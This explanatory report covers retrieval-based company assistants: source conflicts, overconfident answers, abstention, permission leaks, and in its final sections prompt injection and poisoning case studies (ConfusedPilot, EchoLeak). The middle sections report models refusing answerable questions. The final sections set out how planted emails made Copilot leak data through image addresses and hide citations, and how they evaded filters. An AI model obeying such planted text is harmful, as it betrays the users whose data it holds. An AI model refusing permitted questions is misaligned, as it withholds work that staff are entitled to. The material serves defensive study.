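Some methods for resolving conflicts would make the problem worse, because they count passages. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) divides a weight of 1 for each passage between the answer it supports and an undecided share, and passages that give the same answer reinforce one another. Suppose every passage about Hallam's revenue has half its weight on its own figure and half undecided. With one passage for each figure, the two figures get equal weight. But if the system combines the five copies, their joint undecided share falls to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. After it adds the finance report, the mistaken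 figure has 31 times the weight of the finance figure, though the system may still register the conflict.

The small effect of the merged table suggests showing the model one copy of each passage, with a list of the places where it appears. Schuster and colleagues point out that this is harder in a real archive than in an experiment. Near-duplicates can differ in the one figure that matters. Sun and colleagues used near-duplicates with different facts to create their benchmark's questions on conflicting information, and software that merged documents just because they were similar would erase those conflicts.

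Agreement between documents is still good evidence when their authors worked independently. If sales and an outside auditor each added up the invoices and got £4.2 million, a finance team with a different total should check its sums. The software therefore needs to track where a figure came from as well as how often it appears.

### Measuring whether an answer hides a conflict

Most checks of grounding accept a claim if any retrieved document supports it, so they would pass "£4.2 million" without a warning. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, designed a measure that also counts the documents on the other side. It works in three steps:

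1. A language model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. The software calculates two scores from the labels.

The first score is the share of claims that have at least one supporting and at least one contradicting document. For the second, let *s* be the number of documents that support a claim and *c* the number that contradict it. The claim's contradiction ratio is

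*c* / (*s* + *c*)

and the score is the average ratio over all claims. Lower is better for both scores. Suppose the assistant gives the buyer an answer with three claims:

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | In conflict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallam delivered 310 pumps | 2 | 0 | no | 0 |
| Revenue was £4.2 million | 1 | 1 | yes | 0.50 |
| A water company was the largest customer | 3 | 1 | yes | 0.25 |

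Two of the three claims conflict, so the first score is 2/3. The second score is (0 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.25.

The assistant can lower, and so improve, both scores by reporting the conflict. If the second claim becomes "sales reports £4.2 million and finance reports £3.9 million", both documents support it, because the method counts partial support. The scores then fall to 1/3 and about 0.08.

The labelling is accurate on public text. On 2,293 test items, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly decided whether a claim was in conflict 93% of the time. It found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged 2% of the other claims. The researchers examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the test's own labels.

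Asking models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts only slightly reduced the share of claims in conflict in their reports. Three models wrote 100 short reports each from contradictory sources, first with a plain prompt and then with one that included this request. The average share fell from 0.513 to 0.504 for GPT-5.4 Mini, from 0.527 to 0.510 for GPT-5.4 Nano and from 0.539 to 0.520 for Qwen3 32B. Stricter rules raised Qwen3's share to 0.558.

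The measure may explain part of this. If the software splits "sales reports one figure and finance another" into two claims, each can count as one-sided even though the sentence is balanced. The contradiction ratio can also mislead when pages are duplicated. If five copies of a page give the wrong figure and one finance report gives the right one, the wrong figure gets a ratio of 1/6 and the right one 5/6, so the wrong figure looks better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all documents as equally reliable, and suggest weighting them.

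Showing the model the specific conflicts in its first answer helped more than general advice. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% when it revised its answers using these conflicts, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to weigh the evidence. Where the software had detected a conflict, four models corrected between 37% and 74% of their wrong answers and made fewer than 4% of their right answers wrong. In one case, a model changed its correct answer to match several documents that wrongly described chewing gum as illegal in Singapore, where only importing and selling it are banned.

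### Choosing, reporting or referring

When the assistant finds a real conflict, it can choose one document by rank, report both, or send the question to someone responsible for the answer.

Choosing the highest-ranked source suits questions that have one right answer. Wang and colleagues had a model score each source for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. Their software gave more weight to the criteria on which the sources differed most, and authority and recency were the most important. On 200 factual conflicts, this method picked the right source 83% of the time, compared with 78% when a model chose directly. Wang and colleagues warn that the consistency score can favour a wrong majority. Leaving it out reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points, which seems acceptable in an archive full of copies.

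A company can write down who is responsible for what, so the model doesn't have to guess which source has authority. The ranking has to depend on the subject. Finance should outrank sales on last quarter's revenue, but sales probably knows better which customers are about to sign. Models' preference for governments over newspapers doesn't help rank departments within a company. Asking a model which source is more credible is also unreliable. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, the models named one kind of source as more credible but significantly favoured the other when choosing between facts.

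If no ranking applies, the assistant should report both figures with their sources. It should also report both sides of a difference of opinion, where a ranking would do harm by hiding one of them. If the head of engineering likes the new foundry's castings but a junior engineer has found cracks in them, the buyer needs to know about the cracks.

Referral makes sense when the buyer has to act on a single figure and nobody has ranked the sources. The assistant would give both figures and name the person in finance who can settle the matter. This takes that person's time, but they can also correct the wrong report, which would fix the problem for everyone who asks later. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues tested referral. The system in *EVIDENTIALRAG* answers directly when the evidence agrees, explains any disagreement, and declines to answer when the evidence is too weak.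 On ambiguous questions, it handled 51% of conflicts properly, compared with 35% for an earlier method.

The access rule limits all three options. If the buyer is not allowed to open the finance report, the assistant has to answer £4.2 million without warning of the conflict. Only someone who can read both reports can find the conflict, which is a good reason to check the archive for contradictions before anyone asks a question.

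### Does reporting disagreement make answers useless?

A buyer who asks for the notice period wants a number. If the assistant also mentions every old policy, rejected draft and stray email that gives a different number, the buyer will soon learn to skip these warnings and will miss the one that matters.

There is evidence for this objection. When Cattan and colleagues examined unsatisfactory answers from their best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, they found that it often hedged when the sources agreed or when some were merely out of date. But the same model usually failed to report real differences of opinion. The table shows the percentage of its answers that treated the disagreement as the researchers thought proper:

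| Kind of disagreement | Ordinary prompt | Model first predicts the kind | Prompt includes the correct kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Several compatible answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false source | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Opinions or research findings | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Making the model look for disagreement slightly lowered its score when there was none, which is consistent with the objection. Telling the model the correct kind of disagreement, if any, raised its score in every row, because it could then give a plain answer or report a dispute as appropriate. Across all the models tested, supplying the correct kind raised the overall score by an average of 24 points, and supplying a predicted kind raised it by nine.

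*ConflictRAG* uses a different rule for each type of conflict, which had a similar effect. The system ranks sources when they conflict on facts, favors the latest source when information has changed over time, and presents every view when sources differ in opinion. Its share of correct answers was 5 to 6 percentage points higher than with a prompt that asked a model to find and resolve conflicts in one step. About 2 points of that gain may be because the grading model scores well-structured answers higher. When the researchers made the system treat every conflict as factual, its accuracy on one test fell from 71% to 64%.

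The weak point is identifying the kind of disagreement. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in October 2026 on the same web searches. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right kind 70% of the time, and 11 cheaper models built for classification did so between 50 and 67% of the time. Supplying the kinds predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of proper answers from 88 to 92% when one model graded them, but produced no improvement when a second model did. Supplying the correct kind improved the results with both graders.

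Errors in a single source were especially hard to classify. For 96 questions on which the sources agreed, the researchers changed one source so that it gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported some kind of disagreement in 72% of the altered sets of sources, but also in 25% of the unaltered ones. An assistant that passed all these reports on to users would miss more than a quarter of the errors and raise many needless warnings.

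A company can avoid much of this guesswork by recording the explanation for disagreements that keep coming up. Once Hallam has recorded that sales counts orders and finance counts deliveries, the assistant can give the right figure for the question, or both with a short explanation. It can also answer "45 days" without mentioning the rejected draft, and warn users only about conflicts that nobody has settled.

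## Answers that claim more than the documents support

Suppose the buyer asks which supplier contracts end before April. Five do, but the search finds only four. The assistant lists those four, cites each one and adds that no others end before then. All four contracts are genuine and in force, and no record contradicts them, but nothing the model received shows that the list is complete.

This is overconfident synthesis, a conclusion that is firmer or broader than the retrieved evidence allows. It takes four main forms:

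| Form | What the documents contain | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about a fee for ending a contract early | "The early-exit fee is 5%" |
| Unsupported inference | Two late deliveries in October | "The foundry has become unreliable" |
| Incomplete collection | Five contracts that end before April, of which the search found four | "Only four contracts end before April" |
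| Mismatched citation | An amendment that sets the notice period but doesn't mention email | "You can give notice by email", with a link to the amendment |

A sentence may be true even if the passage it cites doesn't support it, and another passage may support it. A reader can discover the mismatch by opening the link. But if an answer lists contracts and leaves one out, opening the links won't reveal the omission, because each link correctly supports the contract it's attached to.

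Dropping a single word can produce an unsupported inference. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an example in which source material saying that most programmes require an English score of 6.5 became "the score needed is 6.5". If Hallam's files say that most suppliers accept notice by email, and the assistant drops "most", the buyer may email a notice that has no legal effect.

### Sufficient evidence, abstention and calibration

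*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, introduced the idea of sufficient evidence. Passages are sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definite answer to the question, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage about Ali's weekend train from Paris to Marseille makes the evidence sufficient.

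Unlike grounding, which is a property of an answer, sufficiency depends only on the question and the passages, so software can check it before the model writes anything. On 115 human-labelled examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly 93% of the time. Sufficient evidence can still be wrong. For example, the 2023 policy is sufficient for the incorrect answer "30 days".

When the documents don't provide enough evidence, the assistant should abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the documents don't settle the question. It can also abstain on one part of a question and answer the rest. Calibration is how closely an assistant's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated assistant is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right.

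Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when they were given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, abstained on 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Some of that drop was justified, because the passages answered some of the questions. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information.

Even when the passages were insufficient, the models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly, partly by guessing and partly from what they had learned in training. Joren and colleagues therefore advise against having a model abstain every time the evidence falls short. That advice applies less well to a company's private records, because a model has not learned facts such as when Hallam's contracts end. It would have to guess, and the buyer couldn't tell whether the guess was right.

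### Missing answers and incomplete lists

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues published a test that covers both kinds of gap. They generated about 500,000 documents for an invented technology company, including chats, emails, support tickets and meeting transcripts, and wrote 500 questions in ten categories. They compared three search methods and had GPT-5.4 write the answers for all three. Keyword search and embedding search each returned ten documents. The third method was an agent that explored the folders for up to ten minutes per question and chose how many documents to keep.

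| Measure | Keyword search | Embedding search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: correct answers | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| All questions: expected facts included | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| All questions: needed documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Answer absent from the archive: correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every relevant document needed: correct | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| Every relevant document needed: documents found | 46.5% | 33.4% | 59.0% |

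A model wrote each question that the documents couldn't answer by reading a group of related documents and writing a question just outside what they covered. The right response was to say that the information wasn't available. The questions that needed every relevant document relied on facts spread over 6.5 documents on average, and no single document contained the full answer.

The likely reason for the difference is that a missing fact is easier to detect than an incomplete list. If the buyer asks when a contract ends and no passage gives a date, the model can detect that the date is missing. But four contracts with four end dates look like a complete answer, even if other contracts are missing.

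Each of these two categories has only 20 questions, so one question changes the score by five percentage points. A perfect score on 20 questions is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%, and a score of 40% with a true rate from about 19% to 64%. The lead authors work for Onyx, which sells company search, and GPT-5.4 both wrote and graded the answers. The scores also don't show how many wrong answers were overconfident, because an incomplete total counts as wrong even if the assistant warns that it may have missed something.

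Some arithmetic shows why complete lists are hard. If a search finds each needed document with probability *r*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* of them with probability *r*ⁿ. With keyword search's overall rate of 68.4% and five documents, that is

0.684⁵ ≈ 0.15

so the search would find all five about 15% of the time. To find all five 90% of the time, it would have to find each one about 98% of the time.

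Real searches probably do better than this, because documents on one subject share wording and a search tends to find or miss them together. In the category that needed every document, keyword search found 46.5% of them. If it found each document independently, it would have about a 2% chance of finding all five that a question needed, yet 40% of the answers were correct. Some documents also repeat facts from others, so an answer can be right without all of them.

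### From "I found no record" to "there is none"

Suppose the buyer asks whether anyone at Hallam has reported a problem with the castings, and the search finds no report. The assistant can conclude that there were no problems only if a problem would have been recorded, the record would have been indexed, the buyer would have had access to it, and the search would have found it.

Let *r* be the chance that all four conditions hold for a real problem, and *p* the chance of a problem before anyone searches. If there are no false reports, the chance that a problem exists although the search found nothing is

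*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 50% and *r* is 68.4%, the result is 24%. The buyer should be somewhat reassured, but "there have been no problems" is far too strong. If *r* is 99%, the result is 1% and that conclusion is reasonable.

Embedding search makes it harder for a model to recognize that the documents don't contain the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that the search always returns the closest passages, even when the answer isn't in the index. For example, the model might receive ten passages about castings and have to notice that none of them reports a problem.

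The inference is safe when the company keeps a complete list and the software reads all of it. If Hallam requires staff to enter every faulty casting in a register, the assistant can look up the supplier there. If it finds no entries, it can justifiably answer, "The register shows no faults as of this morning," though there may be a fault that nobody entered.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured how often models treat a missing record as proof that something doesn't exist. They gave 27 models a March 2025 copy of the wiki for the game Minecraft and asked 300 questions about features that the wiki described only later. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and gave no protection. The armour gives four points. Hallam's assistant could make the same mistake about a policy that the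 directors approved after the last index update.

| Response to the 300 questions | No search | One search | Up to two more searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it lacks the answer | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Denies that the thing exists | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

The extra searches raised accuracy only from 68.5% to 69.3% on 700 other questions whose answers were in the wiki. In one case, a model first answered that it didn't know about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also made models less likely to answer that they didn't know. Searching again can help complete a list, but it also gives the model more material that looks like an answer.

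Thakur and colleagues didn't tell the models that the game might have changed since the wiki was copied. A company might reduce false denials by putting the date of the last index update in its prompt, but the researchers didn't test this.

### When two employees get different answers

When an assistant searches only the documents an employee has permission to open, the same search can be complete for one employee and incomplete for another. Suppose two engineering inspection reports describe cracked castings from a supplier, and purchasing staff can't open them. If an engineer asks whether there have been problems with the supplier, the assistant mentions both reports. If a buyer asks the same question, the assistant answers just as firmly that there have been none, and the buyer might then renew the supplier's contract.

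Database researchers know this problem well. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* distinguishes two designs. In the Truman model, the database silently restricts the results to what the user may see. In the Non-Truman model, it either answers the query as asked or rejects it. Suppose a painter who may see only their own salary asks for the highest salary in the paint shop. A Truman database returns the painter's own salary, and the painter may conclude that nobody there earns more. Wang, Yu and colleagues noted that the field had no formal definition of a correct answer under such restrictions, and proposed one in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*.

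Most assistants with permission filters follow the Truman model, which means they answer from the files the user can open without saying that others were left out. Rejecting every question that might involve a locked file would be more honest, but almost any question about the whole company involves one, so the assistant would be nearly useless. An assistant that rejected a question only when it found a relevant locked file would reveal that the file exists.

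Warnings pose the same dilemma. If the assistant tells the buyer that it has withheld two inspection reports, the buyer can guess that something is wrong with the castings, but if it says nothing, the buyer may believe they are fine. After Hallam locks the restructuring memo, a message about "withheld documents on closing the paint shop" would reveal the closure. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a deliberate form of this guessing, called membership inference, in which an attacker uses a system's answers to work out whether its archive contains a particular document.

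The wording can avoid much of the dilemma:

| Answer to the buyer | Does it mislead? | Does it reveal locked files? |
|---|---|---|
| "There have been no problems." | Yes | No |
| "Two reports exist, but you can't open them." | No | Yes |
| "I found no problems in the files you can open." | Only a reader who overlooks the limit | No |
| "I found no problems in purchasing's files. I can't search engineering's inspection reports for you, so ask the quality manager." | No | Only that engineering keeps such reports |

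The last two answers comply with the access rule only if the software chooses the warning from the question and the asker's permissions, without looking at any locked file. The last answer is the most useful when everyone knows that engineering keeps inspection reports. If a collection's existence is secret, the assistant should use the third answer.

The assistant should use warnings about incomplete searches sparingly, as with warnings about conflicts. It should add one only when the answer depends on having seen every relevant document, such as a list, a total or a claim that something never happened. An answer of "45 days" with a link to the amendment doesn't need one.

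An assistant that reveals nothing from a locked file also hasn't proved that its permissions work. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants keep an owner's protected facts from other people. The assistants that withheld a fact did so because they hadn't found it, not because they had applied the permission. One keyword search left the right record out of its top ten results for 77% of the protected questions.

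### Abstention in small models

Small models can abstain well when the evidence is plainly missing, if they are told to. Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on 30 cases. Each case paired a three-part question with material that covered some or all of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something cut these rates to 0% and 6%. With that sentence, Llama also withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

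Models do much worse when it is harder to notice that information is missing. Chen and colleagues told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" when the passages weren't enough. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of those questions, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions they could have answered. Many of the insufficient sets of passages included some relevant ones and lacked just one necessary fact, which probably explains the difference from Mohammadi's results.

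Models told to abstain may still answer when a passage is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When the passages lacked the answer and the prompt asked the models to abstain, they answered no more than 1% of questions. Setiawan then replaced the right name, date or number in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The models answered 41.6% of those questions, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted error.

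Calling all of these answers overconfident seems harsh, because the passages did support them. Telling a model to abstain when evidence is insufficient doesn't address evidence that is sufficient but false. Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the model's answer from memory and abstaining if the two differed. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but the models then refused about half the questions they had answered correctly from good passages. The method would be useless for Hallam's notice period, which no public model can give from memory.

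The wording of a conversation can also change whether a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested open models with evidence that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. Gemma abstained 32 percentage points less often when an earlier assistant message had stated the claim confidently. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often, perhaps because the user had asked it to confirm something it couldn't. An assistant's early mistake could therefore make it less likely to abstain later in the conversation.

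### Abstention in leading models

Leading models abstain better, but some refuse too much. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, tested 15 models on 114 questions about invented companies and people, in Japanese and English. For most of the unanswerable questions, they took an answerable one and removed the relevant documents. These are averages over the two languages for five of the models:

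| Model | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 21.3% |

Which model suits a company depends on how often its staff ask questions that the documents can't answer. Suppose Hallam's staff ask 1,000 questions and the documents can't answer 100 of them. At these rates, Claude Sonnet 4 would give about four fewer unsupported answers than GPT-5, but it would refuse about 175 more answerable questions. That trade might be worth making for legal advice, but probably not for questions about the canteen. The comparison with Llama also shows that a model that refuses often doesn't necessarily refuse the right questions.

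Questions that draw on several documents are harder to refuse correctly. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single documents, 73.0%, but only 36.1% on several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best on several documents, at 47.4%. GPT-4o rarely answered a question it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

All of these models have newer successors. GPT-5.4's perfect score in Sun and colleagues' test suggests that leading models now respond well when the answer is plainly missing from the documents, but that score is based on only 20 questions. Among the 27 models that Thakur and colleagues tested, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither larger nor newer ones were reliably better at declining to answer when they lacked the information. Most of those 27 were open models or smaller commercial ones, so the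 result may not hold for the most capable models.

A finished product can also be too cautious. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) traced the causes of failures in pilot runs of one vendor's assistant. In a third of those failures, the assistant declined to answer even though the answer was in the passages it had retrieved.

### Checking the evidence before the answer

Checking whether the passages contain enough evidence can stop a model before it writes an unsupported answer. RINSE, a check developed by Chen and colleagues, adds up three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, the second measures whether any passage offers an answer, and the third is a small language model's rating of whether the passages together are sufficient. In tests on pairs of examples, one with sufficient evidence and one without, RINSE gave the sufficient example the higher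 score 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly. RINSE took 36.5 milliseconds per question.

RINSE still ranks about one pair in six wrongly, and a company has to choose the score below which the assistant abstains. Joren and colleagues suggest combining a sufficiency check with the model's own confidence. Among the questions that the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%. Neither method would be likely to detect the missing fifth contract, because nothing in the buyer's question or the other four contracts indicates that there are five.

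### Checking the answer claim by claim

The claim-by-claim comparison that detects conflicts can also catch invented claims. It can catch mismatched citations if the software compares each claim with the passage cited for it and not with the whole set of passages. It works less well on claims that only slightly overstate what the documents say.

Mohammadi's verdicts initially matched a model's on 28 of 30 parts. After he added a category for correct answers that included an unsupported claim, they matched on 18 of 30. With clearer rules and new answers, his verdicts matched those of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 of 30 parts and those of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22 of 30. Haiku found added claims in 2% of its own instructed answers to covered parts, while Sonnet found them in 17% of the same answers, so a company that relied on Haiku as the judge would think the problem had almost gone.

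Some checkers also penalise an assistant for admitting that it doesn't have the information. RAGAS, a widely used tool, measures the share of an answer's statements that the passages support. Because no passage contains the sentence "I don't have that information", RAGAS counted it as unsupported. It marked down all 20 answers in Mohammadi's sample, including five with no unsupported claims. A company that chose its assistant by this score could end up with one that guesses when the documents don't contain the answer.

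### Saying what the search covered

The most direct remedy for incomplete lists is to count. The software can take every contract that the buyer is allowed to open from Hallam's contract register, rather than searching for ones that seem relevant. It can then have the model read the end date in each and report the total. The answer might be "Five of the 45 contracts you can open end before April. I could not read two others." The software should produce these numbers itself, because a model could invent them too.

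This takes 45 readings instead of one search, which is practical for contracts but not for half a million emails. When nobody keeps a full list, the assistant can only name the sources and dates it searched and say it may have missed something. None of the studies above tested whether readers pay attention to such statements.

### Training models to know when to abstain

Developers can also train a model to be less sure of its mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, start from the common approach of rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones, and make the penalty grow with the model's confidence. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the model's confidence, measured as the average probability that it gave to each word or part of a word it wrote, the reward is

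2*y* − 1 − 0.5(*c* − *y*)²

A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores about −1.41, and one with 30% confidence scores about −1.05. The reward for abstaining depends on how the model's other attempts at the same question turned out. Abstaining scores about 0.44 if five of six answers were wrong, but about −0.44 if five of six were right, because the model could probably have answered.

This training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8% across two models and three sets of public questions. The reduction doesn't automatically help the buyer, who sees the answer but not the probabilities behind it.

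Training can also make a model too cautious. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model that its developers had trained to abstain. It abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Chen and colleagues object that rewarding correct answers teaches a model what it already knows, not whether the passages support an answer. If Hallam trained a model on past questions about notice periods, the model could memorize "45 days" and keep giving that answer confidently when the search found no policy, even after the directors had changed the rule again.

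## Instructions hidden in archived files

The castings supplier's quotation is in the buyer's mailbox at Hallam, and it includes a paragraph telling AI assistants to say that the contract cannot end before 2028. If the buyer asks when the contract can end and the assistant answers "2028", someone outside the company caused that error on purpose, whereas the missing fifth contract was an accident.

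If a supplier hides instructions in a file and the buyer's AI assistant obeys them as if the buyer had given them, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, traces the weakness to how retrieval works. The system puts retrieved passages into the same text as the user's question, and the model treats everything there as a possible instruction. Programmers protect databases from a similar attack by checking that each input has the expected format, but this doesn't work for ordinary prose because it has no fixed format.

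Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection in 2023, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its own rules. According to Reddy and Gujral, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called this attack "generative AI's greatest security flaw".

### Injection, poisoning, misuse and ordinary instructions

Corpus poisoning means planting false content in an archive so that the model repeats it as fact. It works without instructions, so a filter that scans for commands will not detect it. The table compares both attacks with two things that people confuse with them.

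| Case | Who wrote the text | Example at Hallam |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Someone other than the asker | The supplier's email tells assistants what to say about its contract |
| Corpus poisoning | Someone other than the asker | A salesperson saves a report with invented revenue figures |
| Misuse by the user | The asker | A painter tells the assistant to drop its rules and list the job cuts |
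| Legitimate instruction | A colleague with a reason to give it | The absence form says "send this form to HR" |

The supplier's paragraph is both an injection and an attempt at poisoning, because it contains an order and a false claim. If the supplier deleted the order and wrote only "this contract runs until 2028", the paragraph would no longer be an injection, but it might work just as well.

If the permission filter works, users who try to misuse the assistant can get only what they could already access. The painter cannot talk the assistant into quoting a memo it never received. An injection is more dangerous because the assistant follows the attacker's instructions with someone else's permissions.

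The absence form is harder to distinguish from an attack, since both contain commands. If a machinist asks what to do with the form, the assistant should answer "send it to HR", because that is what the machinist wants to know. If the machinist only asks for a summary and the assistant emails the form to HR, it has followed a command that the user didn't ask it to carry out. This may do no harm, but an assistant that behaves this way could also send things because of a command in the supplier's email. The assistant should carry out a command in a document only if the user asked for the action or left the decision to it, for example by saying "do whatever this form requires". Leaving the decision to the assistant is reasonable for Hallam's own form but reckless for a stranger's email.

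### Why a company's archive is exposed

Ravia (2025) points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that only employees can open Copilot, but it searches mailboxes that accept messages from outside the company.

A planted document may also have no effect for months, until an employee asks an ordinary question that leads the assistant to retrieve it. An email about one subject matches few questions, which limits the danger, but Ravia's team got Copilot to retrieve a single email in answer to questions on various topics.

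Once the document is in the index, an answer that cites it looks official because the file is in the company's own system. Readers have little reason to suspect a document that the assistant presents alongside the purchasing policy.

Permission filtering doesn't help, because the buyer is allowed to open the supplier's email. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without a permission tricks a program that has it into acting for them. The supplier cannot open Hallam's payroll, but a personnel officer can. If the supplier's email reaches the model when the officer asks a question, the supplier's instructions and the payroll are in the same text.

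### Three conditions for theft

The programmer Simon Willison calls the conditions for stealing data this way a "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a post commenting on Ravia's. The three conditions are that the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and has some way to send information out.

A secret can leak through an image as well as an email. When an assistant's answer on a web page includes an image stored on another site, the browser fetches the image automatically. The request goes to that site's owner, and the image's address can contain text. If an attacker gets the model to write an address that points to the attacker's site and contains a secret, the attacker can receive the secret without the user clicking anything.

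Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, but the assistant has no purpose without private data. Hallam could stop indexing mail from outside, though the buyer would then get no help with quotations, delivery dates or complaints. Blocking the ways data can leave reduces the assistant's usefulness least, so engineers put much of their effort into that.

None of this protects the buyer from a false answer. The supplier wants the buyer to believe that the contract runs until 2028, and that deception requires neither private data nor a way to send it outside the company.

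### ConfusedPilot: a colleague plants a report

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who already work for the company. The researchers set up three employees of an invented clothing firm in Copilot. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report saying that jacket sales rose in every region and that the firm should expand. Eve, who works under Alice, shares a false report saying that sales fell and that the firm should close its operations in those regions. Bob, the sales director, asks Copilot how sales are going.

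The false report alone did not mislead Copilot. It described both reports, said that they disagreed on whether to expand and linked to each, so Bob would probably have grown suspicious of Eve. However, in the answer as RoyChowdhury and colleagues print it, Copilot wrongly attributed the revenue figures from Alice's report to Eve's and said that revenue had fallen.

The attack worked when Eve's document also contained instructions to the assistant. These could make Copilot answer only from the false report, or leave out the citation that would have let Bob check it. Eve could suppress Alice's report without having access to it. The researchers also found that a document could still influence answers after its author had deleted it.

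These experiments used a 2024 version of Copilot, but the failed attempt still shows that protection against pure poisoning depends on the true report existing, Bob having permission to open it, and the search finding it. If any of these conditions fails, Eve's report is the only evidence. Extra copies of her report would also help Eve, since the models Schuster and colleagues tested favoured a repeated answer over one from a government agency.

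RoyChowdhury and colleagues distinguish this attack from poisoning a model's training data, which changes the model. A planted file leaves the model unchanged and affects answers only when the system retrieves it. They consider planted-file attacks easier to carry out and harder to trace.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak allowed someone outside the company to carry out the attack. Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began partial repairs in April, completed a fix on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June.

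The attacker sent one email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions to put the most sensitive information Copilot had into the address of an image. The employee's browser then fetched the image. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the message or click anything in it.

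Microsoft had placed several controls in the way, and all of them failed:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it judged the email harmless.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every form that a link can take.
- The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch material from elsewhere on request.
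- Copilot normally names its sources, but the email persuaded it not to mention the email.

Ravia thinks the underlying fault is what Aim Labs calls an "LLM scope violation". Text from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Sending an email shouldn't give a stranger any more access inside the company than they already had. Ravia argues that naming this narrower fault makes it easier to build a defence against it, just as programmers developed a specific protection against stack overflows after distinguishing them from other memory errors. Aim sells such a defence, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

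Aim told SC Media that EchoLeak scored 9.3 on CVSS, a common severity scale from 0 to 10 (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have let customers stop an attack earlier.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison sees it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible because EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, although it worked on a widely used product and required nothing of the victim beyond normal work.

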